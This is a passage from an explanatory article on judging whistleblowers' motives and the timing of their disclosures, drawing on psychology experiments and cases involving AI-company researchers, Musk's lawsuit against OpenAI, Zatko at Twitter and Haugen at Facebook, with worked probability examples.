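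The figure of three in 200 is more useful because it is exact enough for xAI to rebut with a staff list if it is false. Kim also gave it four months after the planned listing date, when it could no longer affect the sale. Someone who only wanted to spoil the IPO would have had little reason to testify in October, but Kim still had other reasons to, since he had a pending claim for damages and a job at an AI safety organisation.

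## How do observers decide what a whistleblower's motive is?

Readers can only guess from Devin Kim's actions why he sued xAI three days before a share listing. Psychologists call such a guess a motive attribution. Several experiments have measured what shapes these guesses, but few varied how long the person had waited to act.

### Four motives people see

In 2025, psychologists from Munich and Amsterdam published three online studies of how people judge whistleblowers, with participants recruited in Germany. In the first, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance company employee who found out that colleagues were misleading customers about the risks and benefits of the company's products. Depending on the version, he either kept quiet or told the compliance department, the financial regulator or a national newspaper. Participants wrote in their own words why they thought he did so, and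 two coders who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the answers.

Four motives came up most often, and many people mentioned more than one.

| Motive | What the observer thinks the person wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | To help other people | 52% |
| Individualistic | To gain something personally | 36% |
| Deontic | To do the right thing, whatever the consequences | 31% |
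| Competitive | To harm the organisation or people in it | 12% |

A competitive motive here means wanting to hurt the old firm, so even an unemployed whistleblower can have one. The label is confusing because it has nothing to do with commercial competition. A whistleblower who spoke out to please a new employer would have an individualistic motive, even if that employer was a direct rival.

People most often guessed that Stephan wanted to help others, whichever way he reported the problem. When he kept quiet, they most often thought he was looking after himself, and nobody thought he was trying to do the right thing.

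### How going to the press affects a reputation

The psychologists then ran two experiments, one with 125 people and one with 742. Participants imagined being doctors at a hospital where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, billed a health insurer for services that patients never received. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, learned about it. Each participant read one of four endings and rated Bauer's moral character from 1 to 6.

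| What Dr Bauer did | Average rating, 125 people | Average rating, 742 people |
|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | 2.70 | 2.64 |
| Told the compliance department | 4.34 | 4.07 |
| Told the authorities | 4.05 | 3.87 |
| Told a national newspaper | 3.38 | 2.83 |

In the larger experiment, going to a newspaper instead of the authorities lowered Bauer's rating by 1.04 points, a large effect of slightly more than one standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). Going to the authorities instead of the compliance department lowered it by only 0.20 points. Bauer was rated just 0.19 points higher for exposing the fraud in a newspaper than for doing nothing, although this gap was wider in the smaller experiment.

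Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that Bauer had each of the four motives, again from 1 to 6. The psychologists used a statistical model to estimate how much of the drop in his character rating was associated with the change in each motive rating. The table converts their results for the larger experiment into points on the rating scales.

| Motive | Change in rating when Bauer chose the newspaper over the authorities | Share of the 1.04-point drop in character |
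|---|---|---|
| To do the right thing | −1.36 | 0.44 |
| To harm others | +1.46 | 0.22 |
| To help others | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| To gain something personally | +1.02 | 0.02 |
| Not explained by these motives | | 0.26 |

People thought Bauer was considerably more self-interested when he went to the newspaper, but this explained almost none of the damage to his reputation once the model accounted for the other motives. Seeming keen to do harm and less concerned with doing right hurt him more. If the same holds for AI companies, a critic who seems to want revenge will lose more respect than one who seems to want a better job.

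That conclusion is tentative because the experiments varied what Bauer did, not why he did it. People may have disliked him first and then assumed he had bad motives. The two kinds of rating also overlap. Someone who agrees that Bauer "wanted to do the right thing" will nearly always agree that he is a moral person, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match.

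The participants also judged Bauer as his colleagues, whereas most newspaper readers have never worked with the whistleblower they are reading about. The psychologists cite earlier research in which people thought worse of a whistleblower from their own group than of one from another group. They suggest that colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and kept quiet may be harsher still, because the whistleblower makes them look bad. If the hypothetical Ruth's old teammates tell a reporter that she only wanted attention, the reporter should ask whether they also knew about the missing safety test.

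Most real whistleblowers complain to their employer first, but Bauer went straight to the newspaper. The psychologists acknowledge that their scenarios left this step out. People would probably think better of Bauer if he had tried the compliance department and got nowhere, because he would not have skipped a less damaging option, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Personal gain and complicity

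*Stakeholders' Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022), by Brian Richardson and Johny Garner, varied the whistleblower's motive. Some participants read about a whistleblower with altruistic reasons, and others read about one with selfish reasons. The study also varied whether the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing. The participants were university alumni and members of fraternities and sororities.

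Both groups found the innocent whistleblower more likeable and more credible than the complicit one. Motive made a less consistent difference. According to a summary from the University of North Texas, where Richardson works, fraternity and sorority members rated the altruistic whistleblower as more likeable, credible and legitimate than one who acted for personal gain. The study reported no such difference among the alumni.

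Trusting complicit people less is understandable, but it can mislead observers. People who took part in a decision usually know the most about it, and admitting a share of the blame can hurt them, which is some reason to believe them. The engineer who signed off on skipping Ruth's safety test would be a better witness than Ruth, who only found a gap in the records. He would also have a motive to exaggerate how much his managers pressured him, so observers could reasonably believe that the test was skipped but doubt his account of whose idea it was.

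Many former AI employees could face a mild version of this complaint. David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports before he criticised its safety culture. A reader might hold that work against him, but he also learned about the culture by doing it.

### Anonymous reports

Observers have much less evidence about a whistleblower's motive when they don't know who the whistleblower is. In one study, researchers asked more than 80 audit committee members, the directors who oversee a listed company's accounts, to judge the credibility of various allegations. The members largely ignored the anonymous ones, particularly when an allegation threatened the reputation of a company leader.

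An anonymous source can recover some of that credibility by answering questions. Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, tested this on compliance officers and accounting professionals. Each played an outside consultant to an invented company and read messages between an investigator and an employee who was reporting financial wrongdoing. The employee was either named or anonymous, and five versions of the exchange differed in how many messages the employee sent and how much information they contained.

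In *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, Young, Courtney and colleagues (2021) found strong evidence that two-way communication can reduce the credibility gap between anonymous and named employees. They report that the National Whistleblower Center, an interested party, helped to fund the work. The result is still plausible, because an investigator who can ask for a date or an invoice number no longer depends on the first message alone.

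A reporter can question a source who is anonymous to readers. The former xAI employees who spoke anonymously to *The Washington Post*, for example, were presumably known to its reporters. An unsigned forum post comes from someone no reporter has questioned, so it deserves different treatment from a newspaper's anonymous source even if both make the same claim.

### Does waiting look bad?

None of these experiments varied how long the whistleblower waited, and no published experiment seems to have done so for an allegation about a company's products, accounts or safety. Scheetz and Wall studied when people would choose to report a fraud, not what others think of them for waiting. The closest evidence comes from research on sexual harassment and rape cases, in which lawyers often argue about delay.

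Balogh, Kite and colleagues (2003), in *The effects of delayed report and motive for reporting*, played 302 undergraduates recorded testimony from the complainant and the defendant in a woman's harassment case. Depending on the version, she had complained immediately or 18 months later, and her motive seemed altruistic, seemed retaliatory or went unmentioned. Students rated the defendant as more guilty and thought better of the woman when she had complained immediately, or when her motive seemed altruistic. Female students gave more weight to both timing and motive than male students did.

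A larger and more recent experiment found no such penalty for delay. Mcintosh and Davis (2020), in *The “Casting Couch” Scenario*, showed 907 adults in the UK a video of an actor who accused a film producer of rape. The actor had gone to the police after a day, six months or ten years.

| Delay before going to the police | Participants | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 294 | 75% |
| 6 months | 311 | 70% |
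| 10 years | 302 | 75% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. With groups of this size, the true difference between a day and ten years is unlikely to be more than about seven percentage points in either direction. Personal gain did not matter either, as participants found the producer guilty in 73% of cases where the actor had got the part and 74% where the actor had not. The observer's sex mattered far more, with 80% of women and 63% of men choosing a guilty verdict.

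The two experiments' results may differ because attitudes changed in the 17 years between them, especially after the #MeToo movement of 2017 brought many old accusations to light. Another explanation is that Balogh and colleagues let participants hear the defendant, while Mcintosh and Davis presented only the accuser. People may not think much about a delay until someone gives them a reason to be suspicious of it. If so, the experiment by Balogh and colleagues is a better guide to disputes about AI companies, where the company and its supporters will probably bring up the timing.

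Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo (2021), in *The Effect of Delayed Reporting on Mock-Juror Decision-Making*, found a result in the opposite direction. They gave 319 Canadian students the transcript of a fictional trial in which a woman accused a male coworker of harassment or assault. About 40% of the students found him guilty when she had waited 15 years, 55% when she had waited 25, and 49% when she had waited 35. The researchers suggest that people may trust accusations made after very short or very long delays more than those in between.

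This is weak support for a curve. Only the difference between 15 and 25 years was statistically significant, and the three delays did not differ reliably overall (p = 0.09). The students also rated the man's guilt from 0 to 100 and how truthful and believable each person was. Delay had no reliable effect on any of these ratings, but the students should have rated the woman as more believable after 25 years if the wait really made her so.

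There are several reasons not to carry these findings over to AI companies:

- **Length:** Fraser and colleagues' shortest delay was 15 years, far longer than Kim's nine months.
- **Role:** The complainants were the people harmed. An engineer who reports a missing test is usually a witness, so observers can't put her delay down to shame or trauma.
- **Task:** Mock jurors have to decide whether one event took place. A reader of a warning about future AI systems has no such event to decide on.

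Young cites a study of email by Kalman and Rafaeli, who found that an unexpected pause can make people question the other person's intentions, and that the doubts grow as the silence continues. This may not apply to whistleblowers, because someone waiting for an email notices the silence as it happens, whereas the public usually learns of a whistleblower's silence only when it ends, often together with her explanation for it.

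### When a pause looks like care

Tom Tripp, a management professor, thinks a pause can make a whistleblower more credible. He and his co-authors reviewed earlier research on whistleblowing and workplace behaviour and concluded that would-be whistleblowers can use the time to check facts, find allies and lower the risk of retaliation. "Unless your office is literally on fire, it's better to slow down," he told Washington State University, his employer.

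Tripp's example was the complaint that led to the first impeachment of Donald Trump. On 25 July 2019, Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. A US official who had apparently not heard the call spent about three weeks gathering information before filing the complaint. Tripp believed that this visible care had made the complaint more credible and helped make it public. He added in The Daily Evergreen's *Whistleblowers should wait, paper says* that the official had used the time to work out whether what they had heard about was unethical.

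The example is suggestive, but Tripp did not measure how anyone reacted to the three-week wait. The official also took the complaint to a higher authority rather than a newspaper. Judging by the German evidence, that would have improved their reputation however long they had waited. Someone who hears of an event second-hand also needs time to check it, so an instant complaint would have been easier to dismiss as gossip.

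Tripp's view and the harassment experiments are compatible if observers care about what happened during the delay. Balogh and colleagues compared an immediate complaint with one made 18 months later, while Tripp described three weeks of evident work. A direct test would describe the same late allegation to three groups. The first would learn only that the employee had waited six months. The second would also learn that she had spent the time collecting records and writing to managers, and the third that she had spent it looking for a new job. If the second group trusted her most, her account of the delay would matter more than the delay itself.

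### Distrusting the person and believing the claim

Participants in the hospital experiments were told as fact that Dr Schmitt had overbilled the insurer, so they did not have to decide whether to believe Bauer. They still thought poorly of Bauer for going to a newspaper, so people can think poorly of a whistleblower's character without doubting the facts. Because participants already knew the information was correct, the experiments could not measure how much a bad impression of someone lowers belief in what they say.

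Richardson and Garner's study divided credibility into goodwill, trustworthiness and competence, which gives observers one way to judge a whistleblower's motive separately from her claims. An observer might think that a former safety researcher bears her old company ill will, but still consider her an expert on its tests who would not invent a result. Only a low score for trustworthiness or competence is a direct reason to doubt her factual claims.

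Spite counts as evidence against an allegation to the extent that it is more common among people whose allegations are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people making true allegations want to harm their employer, compared with 50% of people making false ones. An observer who learns that an accuser is spiteful should then multiply the odds that the allegation is true by 0.6, the ratio of 30% to 50%. If she had thought it 80% likely to be true (odds of 4 to 1), she should now think it about 71% likely (2.4 to 1). She can be quite sure that the accuser is spiteful and still think the allegation is probably true. Her estimate would fall below 50% only if spite were more than four times as common among people making false allegations as among people making true ones.

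Dislike of a whistleblower can still affect whether anyone finds out the truth. If directors set aside an allegation because they distrust its source, nobody looks for the records that could confirm it. The claim still looks unsupported, which the directors may take as proof that they were right to ignore it.

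## How much should a rival employer, a lawsuit or a shareholding count?

Any damaging story about OpenAI helps Anthropic, Google and xAI whether or not it is true, so the benefit to a competitor is no reason to believe or doubt it. The speaker's own interests are more informative. Someone who works for a competitor, owns shares that the story could affect or supports a lawsuit may have a reason to exaggerate. But it is often hard to tell even whether those interests favor exaggerating the story or playing it down.

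### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge quantity of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

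Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so he had no new employer in AI to please. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon also didn't call the safety work at either company fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such powerful systems.

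The next day he told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

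Someone who wanted only to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to volunteer that, so it counts in favour of his honesty. It also means that "neither company is acting responsibly" was, at least about Anthropic, a warning rather than an accusation of a particular breach that anyone could investigate.

One headline was misleading about both his experience at Anthropic and what he gave up by leaving. Fortune ran the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) under a headline saying that he had quit over what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". The report itself correctly said that the three years covered both companies. He spent most of that time at OpenAI. Three years at Anthropic would have given him vested shares and much more time to see how the company makes decisions.

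### Was the resignation a stunt?

Sceptics suggested two schemes, one of which was a marketing stunt for Anthropic. They reasoned that a technology that might kill everyone must be powerful, and that investors like powerful technology. Anthropic had filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and people expected the listing as early as mid-October.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) accepted that talk of doom had been good for Anthropic's brand but doubted the theory. It argued that banks selling shares in a company worth up to $2 trillion do not want its staff discussing human extinction a few weeks before they meet investors, and that companies usually pay to keep such stories out of the news. This is a good argument, though it assumes that Anthropic's advisers would have had a say.

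Coxon's later conduct is better evidence. On 19 November, the day Anthropic listed its shares, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). They were demanding a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI by itself. A marketing plan would be unlikely to include a protest against the company's main ambition on the day its shares went on sale.

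The other supposed scheme was a campaign for regulation. Parker Thayer, a researcher who had found the timing suspicious, noticed that "AI doomers", people who think AI may well cause human extinction, spread Coxon's post within minutes. According to Ough, Thayer argued that these people depend on the same network of funders as the AI companies. Two of the funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. On this theory, they would profit from rules so expensive that no new company could afford to compete. Elon Musk called the whole affair a "psy op", for lack of a better term.

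The post's fast early spread is weak evidence of a plan, because people who hold the same unusual opinion tend to follow one another and would have shared it anyway. The boldest proposal that followed doesn't fit a profit motive either. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. Musk owns an AI company that competes with both of Coxon's former employers, so anyone who trusts Coxon less because of his shares should trust Musk less too.

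Coxon's reply to the stunt theory was incomplete, however. If frightening talk raises the value of AI companies in general, it also raises the value of OpenAI, which he still partly owned. OpenAI was preparing its own IPO, reportedly at more than $1 trillion. He could also have gained if his post had driven customers from Anthropic to OpenAI. But the post was harsher about OpenAI's staff than about Anthropic's, and he would lose money if governments restricted both companies. The size of his stake is not public, and it is unclear whether he expected the post to raise or lower its value.

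### What his colleagues confirmed

Three safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Jacob Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees worried more than junior ones. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

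The weight of his colleagues' statements depends on which of Coxon's claims they support. He had written that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleagues are excellent witnesses to that, because the claim is about what they and people like them believe. They also spoke while their employer was preparing to sell shares, when it would have been more comfortable to stay silent.

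They gave less support to his charge of irresponsibility. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", although it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also thought the risk from current models was low. The researchers' agreement about whether AI will kill everyone is informed opinion. They had worked with the same systems and read many of the same arguments as Coxon, so agreement among four of them is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be.

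Their views were at least older than the dispute. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Similar fears were on record years before an IPO in 2026. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

Coxon's post had 169 million views by 13 September, while Jan Leike's similar thread in 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg warned against treating the difference as evidence that Coxon was more credible. Economist Timur Kuran and legal scholar Cass Sunstein have described how a claim, true or false, can seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. Public hostility to data centres had also grown a great deal since Leike resigned, so Coxon had a more receptive audience.

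### What giving up money can prove

Axios put Coxon's lost equity in its headline, and many readers probably took the loss as a sign that he meant what he said. A costly signal is an act that supports a person's sincerity because an insincere person would be less willing to accept the loss it involves. Even a large loss is no evidence of sincerity if insincere people would accept it just as readily. Economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with a model of education, in which employers can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the degree teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get.

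By leaving in September, Coxon mainly gave up his first block of shares, which would have vested around 8 November, eleven days before the listing. He also lost the chance to earn later blocks, but he would have had to work for those. Nobody has published the value of the first block. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was a similar signal, but the amount at stake is better known. He risked about $1.7 million of vested units.

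An example with invented figures shows how much giving up shares can count as evidence of sincerity. Suppose that half of the people who publicly criticise their AI company are sincere, and that 30% of the sincere critics would give up a block of shares to speak when they wanted to, compared with 6% of the insincere ones. Sincere critics are then five times as likely to make the sacrifice, so learning that a critic has made it raises the probability that they are sincere from 50% to 83%.

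Sincere people can still be wrong, and insincere people can say things that are true. Suppose that sincere critics are right 65% of the time and insincere ones 35% of the time. Before learning about the sacrifice, an observer should have thought the claim 50% likely to be true. Afterwards, the probability is

0.83 × 65% + 0.17 × 35% = 60%

The observer is now much more confident that the critic is sincere, but only slightly more confident that the claim is true. Even proof of sincerity would raise confidence in the claim to only 65%, however much money the critic had given up.

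The same figures show why observers should not judge people harshly for waiting until their shares vest. In this example, 70% of sincere critics would also wait, and learning that someone waited lowers the probability that her claim is true only from 50% to about 48%. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably had vested stock.

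A sacrifice can be weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Losing the same sum hurts less if a person is already rich, and Coxon's OpenAI equity may have made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic equity. A critic can also hope for fame, a book contract or a job with a campaign group in return. If a company fires an employee a week before her equity vests, she loses as much as if she had quit, but the loss is no evidence of her sincerity because she did not choose it.

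Because he left before vesting, Coxon also held no Anthropic shares that the company could threaten to cancel or refuse to let him sell. Anthropic therefore had less leverage over him than OpenAI once had over its former staff, which may be part of the reason he could speak on the day he left.

### Twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He later sued the company and its leaders, saying they had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. He had started xAI as a competitor in 2023, and OpenAI said he was suing to slow it down for his own benefit. Anyone who supported his case could therefore expect to be accused of helping a rival.

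*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the twelve asked the court on 11 April 2025 for permission to file a brief. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Todor Markov, William Saunders, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Rosemary Campbell, Richard Ngo, Neil Chowdhury, Jeffrey Wu, Girish Sastry and Carroll Wainwright. Most had worked on AI safety or policy. Their lawyer, the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, argued that turning OpenAI into a for-profit company would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", according to NBC San Diego.

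Markov went further in a three-page declaration, alleging that Sam Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practice of making departing employees sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Markov also called OpenAI's charter, its published promise to develop AI for everyone's benefit, a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

OpenAI did not comment directly on what Markov had written about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was only turning its existing for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. It added that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", had the same structure. The comparison was relevant to the argument about structure, but it also reminded readers that some of the critics worked for a competitor.

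Markov was one of them. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. An observer would need to know about both holdings to judge his financial interest. Suppose he owned $2 million of OpenAI equity and $1 million of Anthropic equity, and a victory for Musk would cut the first by 20% and raise the second by 5%. He would lose $400,000 and gain $50,000. To break even, he would need to own four times as much Anthropic equity as OpenAI equity. These figures are invented, but they show that a critic can work for a rival and still have a financial interest in the company he criticises.

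Less than two weeks later, several of the signatories also signed an open letter against the restructuring, separate from Musk's lawsuit, according to Fortune. They would have had less reason to do that if they cared only about helping Musk win.

#### Did delay decide the case?

On 1 May 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the twelve former employees' brief because it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage she was deciding whether Musk's allegations, if true, would amount to valid legal claims, so more facts from other people were of no use. She did not mention when the former employees had come forward, where they worked or whom they were helping.

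Musk's own delay was at issue in the same order. OpenAI argued that he had missed a three-year deadline for his fraud claim, citing a 2019 email in which Altman had told him about a for-profit entity. Gonzalez Rogers left the question open because the email concerned a different part of the organisation from the one Musk said had deceived him.

The case went to trial in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims on 18 May, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. According to the Miami Herald, she said substantial evidence supported the finding and she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk said he would appeal.

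Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Time limits exist partly because memories fade and partly because people should not have to fear a lawsuit forever, so a court can reject a late claim even if it is true. OpenAI's win is therefore not evidence that the twelve former employees were wrong. Their delay did not affect the outcome, because they were not suing anyone.

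### Peiter Zatko and the sale of Twitter

An older case shows how a dated record can help in judging a charge of opportunism. Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020 and was fired in January 2022. He later accused Twitter of serious security failures and of misleading regulators about them. When his complaint became public in August, Twitter criticized his "opportunistic timing" and said it had fired him for poor performance. It also said his account was full of inaccuracies.

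Twitter had an obvious reason to be suspicious of Zatko's allegations, because they could help Musk, who was trying to get out of his agreement to buy the company for $44 billion. A jury found that Musk had defrauded Twitter's shareholders by threatening to leave the deal, and in November 2026 he asked an appeals court to overturn that finding, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026).

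| Date in 2022 | Zatko | Musk and Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| January | Twitter fires him | |
| April | | Musk reveals his stake, then agrees to buy Twitter |
| 13 May | | Musk announces that the purchase is on hold |
| June | Settles with Twitter over lost pay, reportedly for about $7 million | |
| 6 July | Files his complaint with US authorities | |
| 8 July | | Musk says he is ending the deal |
| 23 August | *The Washington Post* and CNN publish the complaint | |
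| 13 September | Testifies to a Senate committee | Shareholders approve the sale |
| 27 October | | Musk completes the purchase at the agreed price |

Zatko went to the authorities two days before Musk formally tried to withdraw from the deal to buy Twitter. His disclosure became public 48 days later, in August. A reader who knew only that date would see a disclosure made eight weeks before the trial over the deal was due to start. His lawyers said he had begun preparing the complaint before anyone knew of Musk's interest in Twitter. If they were right, helping Musk cannot have been his original reason for preparing it. The lawyers were working for Zatko, so a dated letter hiring them would be better evidence than their word.

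Zatko's early start does not show what influenced him later. His complaint had a section accusing Twitter of lying to Musk about the number of fake accounts, which he could not have written before Musk became involved. By July, he or his lawyers must have realised that the sale would draw attention to their case.

Another possible explanation, given the settlement, is that Zatko waited until July to file because he wanted to finish negotiating over his pay before confronting the company in public. That motive would be financial, but it has nothing to do with Musk and is no reason to think the allegations were false.

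Musk cited Zatko's allegations in a new letter ending his deal to buy Twitter. The judge let him add them to his case but refused to postpone the trial. He then bought the company before the trial began, so that court never tested the allegations. Whether Twitter had protected its users' data depended on its systems and records, not on whether Zatko's complaint helped or hurt Musk.

### Combining the evidence

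The three kinds of evidence in these cases are a sacrifice, a stake in a competitor and an independent record, and one case can include all three. Suppose the hypothetical Ruth left her employer before her shares vested and owns shares in a rival. Suppose also that a regulator obtained the company's test log directly from its servers, and the log has no entry for the test she says the company skipped.

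An observer starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. The figures for the sacrifice follow from the earlier example, and the others are invented.

| Evidence | How often it turns up if her claim is true | How often if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she is right, on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gave up unvested shares | 21.6% | 14.4% | 1.5 | 60% |
| She owns shares in a rival | 14% | 20% | 0.7 | 41% |
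| The log has no entry for the test | 60% | 6% | 10 | 91% |

If the pieces are independent of one another, the observer can multiply the ratios:

1 × 1.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 10.5

The odds are now 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91%. Almost all of the change comes from the log. Without it, the odds would be 1.05 to 1, or 51%, because the sacrifice and the rival shares almost cancel out.

No amount of further evidence about Ruth's motives could do the same. In this example, sincere critics are right 65% of the time and insincere ones 35% of the time, so evidence about her sincerity alone can't move the observer's estimate that she is right outside that range. An observer who thinks insincere people hardly ever tell the truth would have a wider range, but even if Ruth were proven sincere, she could still be mistaken.

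Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and they may not be. Ruth's shares in a rival may have made it easier for her to give up those in her former employer, as Coxon's OpenAI equity may have done for him. If that reduces the ratio for her sacrifice from 1.5 to 1.2, the final probability falls only slightly, to 89%. The source of the log matters more. If Ruth supplied it herself, she could have altered it, and the observer might give it a ratio of 3 instead of 10. That change alone would lower the probability to 76%.

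The log can also be evidence against her. If the regulator searched the same servers and found no gap, the probability that she is right would fall to 31%, even though she had given up her shares. A search would find no gap in 40% of cases where the claim is true and 94% of cases where it is false.

No such log exists for Coxon's warning. Observers have to judge his reasons for thinking the race will end badly, and his shareholdings are little help with that.

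Markov's allegation about Altman is closer to Ruth's because documents bear on it. The company papers Altman signed are better evidence of what he knew than Markov's job at Anthropic, and Vox had published them almost eleven months before Markov's declaration.

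## Which disclosure practices make timing easier to judge?

People who go public, companies and reporters can leave records that let outsiders check why a disclosure came out when it did. For example, a dated letter could have supported the account Peiter Zatko's lawyers gave of when he began preparing his complaint about Twitter. Most of these records compromise someone's privacy or safety, so few people leave a complete set.

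### What speakers can put on record

The most useful record is a dated report to someone who could have acted on it. On 17 March 2025, the hypothetical Ruth told her manager about the missing safety test. If she did so by email, anyone who sees the email will know she did not invent the complaint for a share listing eleven months later.

But the email is on Ruth's employer's servers, and taking a copy home may break her confidentiality agreement. She could write her own dated account and leave it with a lawyer. She could also use a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Anyone with the document can compute the same string, but nobody can recover the text from the string. If Ruth posts the hash in March 2025 and the document in February 2026, a match shows that she had written the document by March 2025, but not that it is true. A dishonest person could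 also post hashes of ten different accusations and later reveal only the one that proved convenient.

Employees who report internally also reveal to their employer that they are unhappy, and an employer can hardly retaliate over a report it doesn't know about. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures on people who reported to the agency. About 75% of those with successful cases in 2021 had gone to their employer first, compared with 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer documented retaliation as those who did not. The groups differ, so the true ratio could be quite different.

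Observers should be careful about expecting a dated report from everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people with true allegations have one, compared with 15% of people with false ones. An observer who starts out 50% confident that an allegation is true would become 80% confident on seeing such a report and 32% confident on learning that there is none. That drop would be unfair to an honest engineer whose only manager was the person who cancelled the test, if the observer ignored her situation.

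A statement of interests is easier to produce. It should cover shares in the old company and its competitors, any new employer, any lawsuit, and anyone paying for lawyers or publicity. Jacob Coxon volunteered much of this but not the size of his OpenAI stake, although $5,000 and $5 million would create very different temptations. Disclosing a range would still be useful and would protect some of a speaker's privacy.

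Speakers can also say what they are leaving out. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee explains that the essay never quotes private conversations without permission, which meant cutting material that would have supported its arguments. The former employee tells readers, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." An insincere person could write the same sentence, but it at least separates the claims readers can check from those they have to take on trust.

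Ruth could fit all of this into a paragraph:

> I learned of the missing test on 3 March 2025 and told my manager on 17 March. I first spoke to this newspaper on 9 January 2026, and its editors chose the publication date. I own between $100,000 and $250,000 of shares in my former employer and none in its competitors. I have no new job and am not suing anyone. I may not publish the test log, but I have sent it to the California Attorney General.

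Her manager and the newspaper could both contradict her if she had the dates wrong. Critics could also quote the shareholding in her statement out of context, which is probably why most speakers disclose less.

### Frances Haugen's planned disclosure

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, planned her disclosure in stages. She had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers.

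| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Haugen begins talking to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter |
| May 2021 | She leaves Facebook |
| September 2021 | Her lawyers file at least eight complaints with the SEC |
| 13 September 2021 | The *Journal* begins a series based on her documents, without naming her |
| 3 October 2021 | She gives her name on the television programme *60 Minutes* |
| 5 October 2021 | She testifies to a US Senate subcommittee |
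| Late October 2021 | Other news organisations publish stories from the same documents |

For the first 20 days of the series, readers could discuss the documents but had no named source to attack. Facebook answered the Instagram stories by publishing some of the research slides with its own notes, so the dispute was about evidence. After Haugen testified, the company questioned her qualifications, saying she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Those were fair reasons to doubt her account of what executives were thinking, but they had no bearing on whether the slides were authentic.

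Senator Edward Markey called Frances Haugen a hero. AIWI credits her testimony with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. That probably overstates her role, since drafts of both laws were public before she came forward, though she may well have influenced the final versions.

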